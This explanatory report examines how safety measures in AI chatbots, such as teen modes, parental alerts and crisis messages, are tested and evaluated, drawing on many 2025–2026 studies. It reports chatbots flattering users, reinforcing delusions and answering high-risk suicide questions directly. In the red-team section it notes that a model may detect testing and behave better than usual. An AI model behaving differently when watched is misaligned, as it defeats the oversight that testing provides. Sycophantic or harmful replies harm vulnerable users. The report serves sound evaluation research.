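### How old the models are in medical research

Medicine has much more data on a related delay, the evaluation lag, which is the age of the newest model in a study when the study is published. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for work on generative language models published between January 2023 and June 2026. Their final set had 11,628 records, and the number per quarter rose from 52 to 2,346.

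Only 296 of the records, or 2.5%, were trial-grade studies, which have the designs that can best support conclusions about use with patients. Even that figure is generous, because 208 of the studies were labelled "observational study" in PubMed and only 84 were randomised controlled trials, which assign the treatment or tool at random. Among papers that mentioned safety guardrails, just 0.71% were trial-grade, one of the lowest shares of any theme.

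Bin Tareaf and colleagues used software to find model names in each paper's title and abstract, then matched them to a table of release dates. They measured the lag as the number of quarters between the newest of those releases and the paper's publication. They could calculate it for 5,775 records, about half the total, because most of the other papers didn't name a model in the title or abstract.

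The mean lag grew from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026. The true figures are probably higher. When a paper named only a family of models, the researchers assumed it had used the newest member available when the paper came out, but many studies must have used an older one. If every study used the oldest member instead, the lag grew about twice as fast.

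### Separating researchers' choices from the passing of time

Some of that growth would have happened even if researchers had not changed their habits at all. Once a developer stops updating a model, the model gets a quarter older every quarter, and so does the lag of each new paper about it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues wanted to know how far researchers had kept up by moving to newer models, so they worked out what would have happened if nobody had moved:

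1. They took the papers from 2023 and calculated what share of them had each model family as the newest one named.
2. For each later quarter, they calculated the average lag separately for papers on each family.
3. They combined these averages using the 2023 shares, as if researchers had gone on choosing the same families in the same proportions.
4. They compared the growth of this imaginary lag with the growth of the real one.

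With the 2023 mix, the lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92 quarters by mid-2026. The growth is below one because developers kept releasing new versions of some of the families. The real lag grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter. The share of the ageing that researchers avoided by moving to newer models is therefore:

share avoided = 1 − (0.329 ÷ 0.753) = 56%

The margin of error runs from 50% to 65%. If researchers had kept up completely, the share would be 100% and the lag would have stayed the same.

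Suppose every paper in the first quarter tests a model that is one quarter old, and its developer never updates it. Ten quarters later, that model is eleven quarters old. If half of all papers have by then switched to a model that is one quarter old, the average lag is six quarters. The lag has grown by five quarters instead of ten, so switching to a newer model has prevented half of the increase.

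### Do trials lag because they are slow?

Randomised trials tested older models than any other kind of original study did. The median trial tested a model released seven quarters (21 months) earlier, compared with one quarter for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review). The reason seems to be that trials take longer. Bin Tareaf and colleagues say a trial takes one to two years from design to publication, while developers replace model families every six to nine months, so three or four successors could come out before the results of a two-year trial are published.

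They reject that explanation. Of the 58 randomised trials that named a model, 62% had used a discontinued model family, meaning one with no new release since the start of 2024, compared with 16% of preprints. Among families still receiving releases, trials tested models only 0.02 quarters older than other studies did. They conclude that trials lag mainly because of which models their designers choose. That would be good news, since choosing a newer model is easier than speeding up a trial.

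The comparison includes only 22 trials. Its margin of error, about half a quarter either way, rules out a large difference but not a small one. The researchers acknowledge this and say the result doesn't prove that slowness has no effect.

The method for dating models is probably a bigger weakness. Suppose a team tests an early version of a model in 2023, the developer keeps updating the model, and the results are published in 2025. If the paper names only the model family, the method treats the trial as a test of the newest version available in 2025. A slow study can therefore look nearly as current as a fast one if the family still receives releases. This mistake would be difficult to correct from titles and abstracts, because only half of the trials gave a version or access date there, the lowest share for any kind of original study.

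The label "discontinued" causes a similar problem. A team that started a trial in early 2023 with the model behind ChatGPT was using a current product, but if it published in 2025, its trial counts as one whose team chose a discontinued model family. Medical trials clearly tend to use old models, but it is unclear from the data how much of this is due to the choice of model and how much to slow research.

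These figures describe the age of models in medical papers, so they are only a rough proxy for how long safety measures are in use before they are tested. If a company moves an untested crisis message from model to model for three years and a researcher then tests it on the newest one, the lag measured by the model's age may be a month, even though people have relied on the message for three years. Strong studies are probably scarce for safety measures too, because outcome evaluations need the same slow designs, and the groups that test teen modes have far less experience and money for running them than medicine does.

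### Papers that test models behind the frontier

Age in months is a crude measure of how outdated a test is, since some models improve on their predecessors far more than others. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) instead measured the gap in capability, in law, coding, education and scientific reasoning as well as medicine. Of 112,303 candidate papers, they kept 18,574 that evaluated language models.

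They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, with which the research organisation Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5 is fixed at 150. The gap for each paper is:

gap = score of the best public model at the time of the test − score of the model tested

The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one, and this gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9. The median gap was about a third larger than the 7.9-point difference between them.

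The evidence that the gap exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. Only about 18% of the papers with full text available reported when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. If they dated a test too late, they compared the tested model with rivals that did not exist at the time of the test. In the 746 papers that gave a date and named a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may inflate the gap, or researchers who take care to report dates may also tend to use better models.

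Part of the gap arises because researchers choose a cheaper version of a model, such as GPT-4o mini, when the full version is available. That is a mistake in a study of what AI can do at its best, but it can be the right decision when testing a safety measure, because the test should reflect the model people actually use. Few teenagers are likely to pay for the most capable model, so *SAFE-Teen* approximated the free versions of some popular chatbots.

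Broad conclusions are a more serious problem for readers interested in safety. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, although the researchers tested particular models. A parent who reads that AI chatbots miss signs of an eating disorder can't tell whether the finding applies to the chatbot on her daughter's phone or only to a version that the company withdrew a year ago.

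### How product updates make a result expire

A test result describes a product as it was on the days of the test. On 6 August 2025, the Associated Press reported on the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test of ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5 the next day, so anyone who then tried to check the finding in ChatGPT might have been using a different model from the one tested.

Sometimes the tested system is no longer available. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI models can tell from recordings that a speaker is a child. The company behind one of the models replaced it with a successor that refused nearly every question about age and never gave an age. An error rate measured on the old model is therefore of little use in judging the new one.

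An update can also make a good test result out of date. In February 2025 OpenAI made changes that made ChatGPT's default model more permissive. The technology news site TechCrunch then tested accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17 and found that the protections against sexual content often failed, as the Hungarian news site Index reported in *A ChatGPT szexuális fantáziákról beszélgetett kiskorúakkal* (2025). TechCrunch thought the February changes might be partly responsible. If so, parents relying on a successful test from January would have been wrongly reassured by March. OpenAI called the failure a bug and said it was working on a fix, which would have made TechCrunch's result out of date too.

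Some measures change without announcement. OpenAI says it will "continuously refine" its age prediction model, according to Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s*. Common Sense Media used 982 prompts to test the version running at the time, and outsiders have no obvious way to know when a later version differs enough to need another test. Updates also complicate comparisons. Common Sense Media ran its two rounds on ChatGPT weeks apart and warns that it can't separate the effects of the teen mode from those of any change to the underlying model between rounds.

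Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, call the question of whether evidence still applies its "temporal validity". They sketch the decline with a formula in which confidence starts at some level and falls by a constant percentage per unit of time:

confidence at time *t* = initial confidence × e^(−λ(*t* − *t*₀))

Here *t*₀ is the date of the test, and a larger λ means that the evidence loses its value faster. They offer this only as an illustration and present no data. They also point out that real evidence often loses its value in jumps. That seems to describe AI products better, because a result may hold for months and then suddenly stop holding after an update.

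A safety measure that was well tested in its first month can be effectively untested again by the end of its first year, because updates to the product can change the behaviour that outsiders tested. Suppose each update has a 10% chance of doing this, independently of the others. The chance that nothing relevant has changed after *n* updates is then 0.9ⁿ, which falls below half after seven updates. That takes seven months if the company updates monthly, and under two months if it updates weekly. The 10% is invented, and the real figure will differ between products.

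Test results can become outdated even when the software stays the same, because users learn how to get around it. Srivastava and Sah give the example of customers who learn to game a chatbot. Teenagers can learn from one another how to get around a parental control. A measure that stops most of them in its first month may stop far fewer a year later, and repeating the test with the original prompts would not show the decline.

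Findings about how a product is set up tend to stay true longer than findings about what its model writes. Both informal testers in October 2025 pointed out that a child could avoid ChatGPT's parental controls by logging out. A better model doesn't fix that, but changing what people can do without an account might. A year later, after OpenAI had changed its models and launched a new teen mode, the parental alerts still depended on linked accounts.

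## How can outsiders test whether a live safety measure works as advertised?

Outsiders mostly test live safety measures by posing as the users the measures are meant to protect, or by having software do it. Small choices about accounts and timing can decide the result of these tests.

### A simulated-user test, step by step

For a parental alert, a careful test would run like this:

1. Turn the company's claim into a statement that a test could contradict. OpenAI offers parents "safety notifications in limited high-risk situations", and no number of missing alerts could disprove that. A checkable version would be: if a teenager's account has been linked to a parent's for at least a day and the teenager writes plainly about self-harm, the parent gets a message within an hour in at least 95% of cases. The hour is OpenAI's own target, according to Engadget, but the tester has to supply the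 95%. Testers should also announce their questions in advance, as Common Sense Media did for ChatGPT for Teens, because it is then harder to report only the most striking results.
2. Write the personas. Each needs an age, a history, some opening messages and a plan for how the disclosures deepen. Some should be in no danger, since a system that sent an alert about everybody would pass a test made up only of crises.
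3. Have clinicians decide in advance which messages require which response. Three psychiatrists did this for Common Sense Media and marked 201 of 390 mental-health messages as needing a crisis resource. If experts decide only after reading the replies, a warm and fluent reply may persuade them that no hotline was necessary.
4. Create the accounts, and record each one's registered age, subscription, memory setting and time of linking.
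5. Send single messages and hold long conversations, and repeat both.
6. Score the replies against the clinicians' list. Ideally two people score each reply without knowing which version of the product wrote it. Common Sense Media recorded separately whether a reply named a hotline, a particular kind of professional, a general medical resource or a trusted adult, but it did not calculate how often its scorers agreed.
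7. Show the company a draft so that it can correct facts, and rerun any part of the test that turns out to be faulty.

When Common Sense Media assessed ChatGPT for Teens, it received no alerts from more than a dozen newly created accounts. After reading the draft, OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time and others for longer, and Common Sense Media stood by its interpretation. OpenAI also blamed technical errors and said the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work in practice, according to Education Week's *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (2026).

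OpenAI added the three-hour condition to its help page only after this exchange, so parents could hardly have known about it either. The exercise was therefore a fair test of whether alerts work as advertised. It was a weaker test of whether OpenAI's software recognises a crisis, because an account linked an hour earlier could not have produced an alert however good the software was. Repeating the test with accounts linked for a day or more would be the simplest way to find out whether it does.

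### The app and the programming interface can give different answers

Large tests such as *SAFE-Teen* usually use the programming interface (API), which lets developers send messages to a model from their own software. This is quicker than typing into an app. But the app adds the company's instructions, filters and crisis messages, so an API test can miss the measure the testers want to check.

Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, measured the difference between app and API replies to questions about suicide. They sent each of 30 questions, which 13 clinicians had rated for risk, to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama 100 times through the public web app and 100 times through an API, for a total of 30,000 replies. They then counted the "direct" replies, which gave specific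 information or guidance on the question asked.

| Questions | Direct replies through the API | Direct replies in the app |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 77.4% | 62.2% |
| High risk | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| Very high risk | 24.8% | 4.6% |

The gap varied a lot between companies. In the researchers' statistical model, it was 29 percentage points for Grok and under four for ChatGPT, while Gemini was slightly more direct in its app. On one very-high-risk question, Claude and Grok answered directly every time through the API, but in their apps Claude never did and Grok did 16 times out of 100. ChatGPT showed the opposite pattern on the same question, answering directly once through the API and 25 times in the app.

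A direct reply can be appropriate. If someone with suicidal thoughts asks for advice, a clinician would want a direct reply that includes a crisis line. The study also used single questions in English, and it sent the API no added instructions where it could avoid them. Other companies' products built on these models usually do add instructions, so the researchers expect those products' results to fall between the two columns.

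Other studies have found that the app can behave better or worse than the API. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations in which a simulated user raised conspiracy theories, signs of psychosis or pseudo-science. With ChatGPT-4o, bad behaviour such as reinforcing a delusion was nearly twice as intense through the API as in the app, and the app referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5, the app did somewhat worse than the API. Each figure is based on only 14 conversations per model and access route.

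Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven systems through both the API and the chatbot interface, within seconds of each other (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*). Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. In a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points better through the API than through the chatbot interface.

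The researchers then added publicly circulated copies of the apps' hidden instructions to the API to make it behave like the app. The average gap in accuracy, counting differences in either direction, fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. They could not confirm that a company runs the same model in its app and its API, so some of the gap may come from different versions. Web search is another difference, so *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) tests both ChatGPT's app and its API with search on and off.

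Since the app is safer than the API in some comparisons and less safe in others, testers can't apply a standard correction to API results and have to test the app itself. This is slow, because companies limit how many messages an account can send, and their terms may forbid automated use. Wang and colleagues kept to 150 questions every three hours. Automation doesn't seem to distort the replies much. When Cantor and colleagues entered 330 messages by hand, the results closely matched those from their software.

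### New accounts and used accounts

New accounts are convenient for testers, but most teenagers who use a chatbot have an account with a history. Common Sense Media got no alerts from new accounts and four from accounts it had used for weeks of crisis testing. It concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious any one message is.

That may be right, but the two groups of accounts differed in other ways. The older accounts had hundreds of messages, and so many more chances to set off an alert. Testing on them also ran for weeks, so the three-hour condition is unlikely to have prevented alerts. They were also paid, while the new accounts were free. In a cleaner test, testers would create all the accounts on the same day, link them immediately and give them the same subscription. They would then use half for homework and half for conversations with signs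 of distress. After a month, they would send the same explicit message from every account.

Academic testers often remove account history so that one trial does not affect the next. The Cantor and Wang teams switched off memory where they could, and the Kirgis team used temporary chats. Their results therefore describe a chatbot that has no information about the user.

### Short exchanges and long conversations

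Common Sense Media tested four chatbots in 2025 and found that they often handled a single clear statement about mental health well, but did much worse when the signs emerged gradually over a long conversation. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* reports that OpenAI has admitted its safeguards become less reliable as a conversation goes on.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how nine chatbots' behaviour changed over the course of 810 simulated conversations. The researchers simulated 30 types of user by combining five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six aims, such as seeking reassurance. Concerning behaviour increased from turn to turn, most steeply with users who showed signs of mania or psychosis. The chatbots behaved better with simulated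 users who had the same six aims but were psychologically healthy adults.

Part of the increase may come from the test's design. The program that played the user was told to steer the chatbot towards a safety failure, and it ended the conversation once it judged it had succeeded. Real users in distress are not usually trying to make the chatbot fail. The conversations also lasted at most ten turns, so they can't show what happens after two hours.

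Averages over a whole conversation can hide when a chatbot refers a user to outside help. Kirgis and colleagues found that, in the app, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 made such referrals about equally often but at different points in the conversation. A referral on the second turn is more useful to a user in crisis than one on the eighteenth, so testers should record the turn of each referral as well as the total number.

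### Why before-and-after tests are hard to read

Changes to the underlying model can be large enough to distort a comparison between tests before and after a launch. Kirgis and colleagues tested one API model twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed, although its name had not changed. If a company had launched a crisis message between the two tests, evaluators could have attributed the whole change to the message.

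Two accounts may get different versions of a product on the same day. During one of Common Sense Media's crisis conversations, ChatGPT showed the tester two replies to choose between, one from a new version. Companies routinely run such comparisons, and outsiders can't tell which accounts are taking part.

If users can turn a measure off, testers can avoid most of this by running accounts with and without it at the same time. If they can't, comparing against accounts that never receive the measure can help. In an invented example, teenagers' accounts show a hotline in 80% of crisis conversations before a teen mode launches and in 70% afterwards, while the figure for adults' accounts falls from 80% to 72% over the same weeks. The best estimate of the teen mode's effect is then a fall of two percentage points, not ten. This assumes that the model update affected adults and teenagers equally,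 which outsiders can't check.

### Can software do the scoring?

Clinicians can't read tens of thousands of replies, so researchers often have a language model score them. They check this "judge" by comparing its scores with clinicians' scores on a sample of the replies.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) compared clinicians' ratings with those of the automated judge in VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. The team includes staff of Spring Health, a mental-health company that also employed all six clinicians. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five points, such as whether the chatbot asked about the user's safety and whether it guided the user to human help. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and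 the judge scored 0.81 against the clinicians' majority rating.

Some of the disagreements behind the average were serious. When two clinicians differed, the most common split was between best practice and a high potential for harm. The language model acting as judge identified between 77% and 85% of the clinicians' consensus ratings of high potential for harm, depending on which model was used.

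Weilnhammer and colleagues, one of whom works at Microsoft AI, had 27 clinicians rate single exchanges for concerning behaviour. The software judge's ratings correlated with the clinicians' at 0.49, while two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange correlated at 0.41. The judge's correlation can be the higher of the two when individual clinicians' ratings are noisy. If each rating is a shared clinical view plus independent random error, a perfect measure of the shared view would correlate with a single clinician's ratings at only about 0.64 (the square root of 0.41). On that assumption, the judge's correlation with the shared view is 0.49 ÷ 0.64, or a little under 0.8.

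The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one clinician, at least on this task, but one clinician is not a very reliable measure. The higher agreement in the VERA-MH study probably owes something to its method. Its clinicians trained together and used a form with 30 specific items, whereas an overall impression of how concerning a reply is leaves more to taste. (The two studies also used different statistics, so 0.77 and 0.41 are not directly comparable.)

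Good agreement shows that the software applies a set of criteria much as clinicians would. It doesn't show that the criteria are right, because the software can reproduce the clinicians' mistakes. Nor does it show that simulated users resemble real ones. Clinicians in the VERA-MH study rated the realism of the simulated users' communication at a median of three out of five, and their impression of how openly a user disclosed risk matched the researchers' instructions only 37% of the time. Clinicians in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues gave a higher median realism rating, four out of five.

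A judge's agreement with clinicians may not carry over to a new chatbot either. With GPT-4o as the judge, VERA-MH's agreement with the clinicians was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 on those with Gemini 3, though each figure comes from only 30 conversations. A judge may also favour models from its own family. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, Claude models simulated the user and did the scoring, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the safest score, 1.02 on a scale where 1 means no concerning behaviour. When GPT-5 did both instead, that score rose to 1.9, still lower than any other chatbot's score in the original test.

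A judge can also overstate the rate of rare failures. Suppose it catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones. If 240 of 1,000 replies are harmful, it flags 192 of them plus 38 acceptable ones, and the total of 230 is nearly right. If only 10 are harmful, it flags 8 of them plus about 50 acceptable ones, so the reported failure rate is almost six times the true rate. Before anyone publishes a rate, clinicians should therefore read the flagged replies and check a sample of the unflagged ones for misses.

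### What no alerts in 12 accounts can prove

Suppose that testers run 12 accounts and no alert arrives. The true alert rate could still be well above zero. The 3/*n* rule for failures in pre-release tests works here too, but it is rough for so few accounts. For the exact limit at 95% confidence, set the chance of seeing no alerts in *n* independent accounts, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to 5% and solve for the true alert rate *p*:

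upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The bound is about 22% for 12 accounts. If only six of them had been linked long enough to be valid, the bound would rise to about 39%. Six is only an example, because Common Sense Media did not publish how many of its accounts met the three-hour condition.

The same result is much stronger evidence against the claim that alerts are reliable. If half of all crises produced an alert, a test of 12 accounts would produce no alerts only once in 4,096 tries, and a test of six accounts only once in 64. So even if half of the accounts were invalid, the result would contradict a promise that parents usually hear about a crisis under these conditions. But the calculation assumes that the accounts are independent. If one technical fault blocked the alerts for all of them, they count as a single observation, and neither figure applies.

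Testers can detect an alert that often fails with a dozen accounts, but they need far more to confirm that one is reliable. To be 95% confident that alerts arrive at least 95% of the time, they would need 59 accounts with no missed alerts, or 93 with one missed alert.

### What a clean result can prove

The reverse case is a test in which the product never gives a harmful reply. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far such a clean result should change anyone's mind. (Red-teaming means attacking a system in order to find its faults.) The paper compares two possibilities, a higher harm rate *p* and a rate half as large. After *n* clean replies, the odds in favour of the higher rate shrink by this factor:

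factor = [(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

Suppose a model gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public benchmark. This result is 0.07 times as likely if the model's true rate of harmful replies is one in 100 as if it is one in 200. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now put the higher one at about 7%. For rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the factor is 0.77, and the same person should only go from 50% to 44%. The same test therefore provides much less evidence about rare harms.

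Kaur proves that, for any limit on the number of prompts, some harm rates are too low for a clean result (no harmful replies) to meet a chosen standard of evidence. If the limit is 100,000 prompts and a clean result only has to halve the odds that the product is unsafe, the cutoff is about one harmful reply in 72,000. Above that rate, a large enough clean test does count as evidence of safety. With 520 prompts and a suspected harm rate of 1%, a clean result is stronger evidence of safety than a single harmful reply would be of danger.

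The proof assumes roughly independent trials, but 100 rewordings of one message are not independent. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, in which case more prompts of the same kind would add little evidence.

A test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can provide more evidence than a longer test. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of their previous value. A fixed set of prompts would need roughly 4,400 clean replies to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of one in 1,000. If the attack also succeeded against 85% of safe models, a failed attempt would cut the odds by only a third. This is a reason to test responses to crisis messages with gradual and indirect disclosures, since chatbots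 that respond well to a single explicit statement may differ greatly when a teenager only hints at the problem.

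## How can anyone tell whether a safety measure reduces harm?

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin asks of every claim about a chatbot's effects, "Compared to what?" Anyone who runs an outcome evaluation has to answer the same question, and the table lists six designs that can help.

| Design | What it needs | What it can show | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised holdout | A random share of users who get the measure later, and the same records on everyone | The average effect on anything the company can observe | The company, or outsiders with its help |
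| Staggered rollout | Different launch dates for different groups, ideally in random order | The effect, if the groups would otherwise have changed in step | The company, or outsiders who have the dates and outcome data for each group |
| Interrupted time series | Many measurements before and after a known date | A sudden change at launch, if nothing else happened then | Anyone with a suitable public data source |
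| Recruited trial | Volunteers, random assignment and a version of the measure that the researchers control | Effects on common outcomes over hours or weeks | Universities and other outsiders |
| Donated chat logs | Users who agree to share conversations, preferably from before and after | What real people do after a warning or referral | Outsiders, with users' consent |
| Linked records | Permission to match users with hospital, crisis-line or complaint records | Harm that happens away from the product | Companies and record holders together, or researchers with users' consent |

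Logs and linked records show what happened to people, but researchers still need one of the other designs to work out why.

No company appears to have published a randomised holdout for a chatbot safety measure, and nobody appears to have published an analysis of a staged rollout. There have been opportunities, since OpenAI rolled out both its teen mode and its age prediction in stages. But a staged rollout makes a good experiment only if the company randomly chooses who gets the measure first. If it starts with its most active accounts, the early and late groups differ in more than when they got the measure.

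### Why rare harms need so many people

Suppose that 15 in every 10,000 users have a self-harm crisis in a given week, and that a new measure would cut this to 12. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that the trial would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. They also test at the 5% level, so a measure with no effect would appear to have one only one time in 20. The number of users needed in each group is then:

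*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With rates of 0.0015 and 0.0012, each group needs about 235,000 users.

The number is so large because the formula divides by the square of a tiny difference. If the measure prevented half as many crises, the trial would need about 990,000 users per group. If crises were 100 times rarer and fell by the same proportion, it would need over 23 million. Counting for ten weeks instead of one would cut the original figure to about 23,000 if different people had crises each week. In practice, many of them would be the same people, so the saving would be smaller.

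Low take-up means a trial needs even more people. Suppose a parental alert cuts crises by a fifth among teenagers with linked accounts, but only a fifth of teenagers have them. The rate among all teenagers then falls from 15 to 14.4, and a trial of all teenagers would need about 6.4 million in each group. A trial that randomised only linked families would again need 235,000, but its result would apply only to families like those.

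Outsiders can't afford trials of this size. One two-week study of chatbot warnings paid participants up to $100 each, and paying two groups of 235,000 at that rate would cost up to $47 million. A company with 50 million weekly users could withhold the measure from about 131,000 of them, or 0.3%, and compare them with nearly everyone else. It would need fewer than 235,000 people without the measure because the other group would be so much larger.

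### What trials of warnings and reminders have found

Recruited trials are practical when the outcome is something that every participant has to some degree, such as trust or loneliness, and researchers can measure it on a scale. The largest recent one on chatbot warnings is by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 adults discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. Chance decided which banner each participant saw above the chat:

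- No banner.
- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A warning that the chatbot may agree with users even when they are wrong.
- The same warning, plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

The plain reminder had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two stronger warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect, and made people slightly less likely to want to use it again. But participants who saw these warnings were about as convinced that they had been in the right as participants who saw no banner, and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

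The trial didn't rule out a small benefit. The researchers had decided beforehand that the smallest effect worth caring about was 0.15 standard deviations, and for the stronger warnings, the margin of error included reductions of 0.19 and 0.20 in people's belief that they were right. The trial also covered a single conversation of eight turns, whereas someone with an AI companion may see the same reminder every day for a year.

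Reminding people that they are talking to a chatbot could also do harm, and some laws already require these reminders. In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that a reminder could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). They want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best (Michigan State University, 2026). The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues can't settle their concern, because it recruited people who had been in disputes and did not measure loneliness or distress.

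Nobody appears to have published a trial of break reminders in a chatbot, or one that randomly limited how long people could use a chatbot. The nearest evidence comes from trials that assign people to use one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people either talk to the companion app Replika or play word games for 21 days. The trial found no overall effect of the chatbot on loneliness or relationships among its 183 participants, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. A trial of that size would usually miss effects smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. The result suggests that limiting use of companion apps might do little for the average user, but it doesn't show what would happen to a heavy user who had to stop suddenly.

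### Looking for a jump on the launch date

Researchers can use an interrupted time series to study sudden changes of this kind without recruiting anyone. They measure something every day for months, fit a trend to the days before the change, and look for a jump or a new slope afterwards. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) applies this method to a Reddit community for people with AI partners, with the release of GPT-5 as the change.

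A change in a single time series may have another cause, such as a news story or a school holiday in the same week. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by combining 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed or withdrew an AI companion, and by using unaffected Reddit communities to account for wider trends. One of these occasions was Character.AI's decision in October 2025 to bar under-18s from open-ended chat, which followed legal pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Across the events, Reddit posts expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling immediately after the change. On several measures, the effects were worse when the change removed more of what sustained users' relationships with their companions.

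This is probably the best evidence so far that a limit on use can hurt people in the short run, but it doesn't show that limits do more harm than good. Many of the 30 events were ordinary product changes or shutdowns, so the average is weak evidence about safety measures in particular. Do and colleagues also included most kinds of change only if there was a documented negative reaction from users, so the sample overrepresents changes that went badly. People who benefited, such as a teenager who slept better after losing access to a companion, also had little reason to post about it on Reddit.

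In an older case, the company behind Replika removed erotic roleplay for all users and strengthened its age checks. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treats the removal as a natural experiment. According to Do and colleagues, it found that users mourned and their mental health worsened, even though they could still talk to their companions. Again, the people studied were those who had lost something. A different study would be needed to find out whether the change protected any minors.

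### Conversations that users agree to share

For *Safety Nudges* (2026), Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues asked users for data because they had none from companies. They built a browser extension in which a second AI model checks each reply from ChatGPT or Claude and flags problems such as overconfidence or flattery. The extension hid its flags from the 45 participants for one week, while still recording them, and showed them for a second week. Hiding the flags at first was clever because it let the researchers see how people respond to a questionable reply without a warning.

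Participants challenged the reply, checked a fact or asked for a source 8.7% of the time after a hidden flag and 10.8% of the time after a visible one. The difference was not statistically significant when the researchers compared each person's two weeks. Yet 44 of the 45 participants said the tool had made them more aware of potential harms.

Without a comparison group that saw no flags in either week, nobody can tell how much of even that small difference came from the flags. Participants could also earn up to $40 for rating the flags, so they may have paid more attention to them than people would in ordinary use.

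People who know that researchers will read their chat logs may also have painful conversations elsewhere. Three-quarters of the participants said they regularly used chatbots for personal or life advice, but only one of the 520 conversations logged in the first week was mainly about mental health, and none of the 591 in the second week were. A study of crisis messages that relied on donated logs could therefore run for months without recording a crisis.

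*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with people at high risk instead. Researchers would follow teenagers who had recently been in a psychiatric hospital and ask them several times a day about their mood, suicidal thoughts and sources of support. The teenagers would download and share their chatbot transcripts, so researchers could compare a conversation with how the teenager felt that evening. A few hundred participants might be enough to observe some crises, though a study of a safety measure would still need a comparison group.

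### Matching users to outside records

No published study appears to have linked a chatbot safety measure to health records. Zuromski and colleagues found no prospective study of how chatbot use affects young people's suicide risk or whether they seek help. They suggest that companies work with crisis organisations to count how many users make contact after being referred. All four researchers work at Crisis Text Line, a US charity that answers messages from people in crisis, so they know the field well but also have a stake in referrals.

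A trial on Reddit used platform records to measure harm in a milder setting. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) recruited people who had posted toxic comments and randomly assigned some of them to talk with a chatbot about it. The control group had also volunteered, so both groups were made up of people willing to discuss their behaviour. The researchers checked Reddit's records to see whether moderators removed participants' comments in the following month and, in one wave, whether Reddit suspended participants. The conversations produced no measurable reduction in toxic behaviour.

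This trial tested a chatbot as the remedy, so it doesn't show whether safety measures inside AI products reduce harm. The same method could work for a filter against harassing images, with victims' complaints as the outcome. However, complaint records can mislead, because a new reporting button can increase complaints even as harm falls.

### When an easier outcome gives the wrong answer

Serious harm is rare and hard to observe, so most studies use a surrogate outcome, something easier to measure that should change with the harm. A surrogate is trustworthy if changing it also changes the harm and the safety measure has no other important effect on the harm. Both conditions can fail for the surrogates that companies and researchers commonly use.

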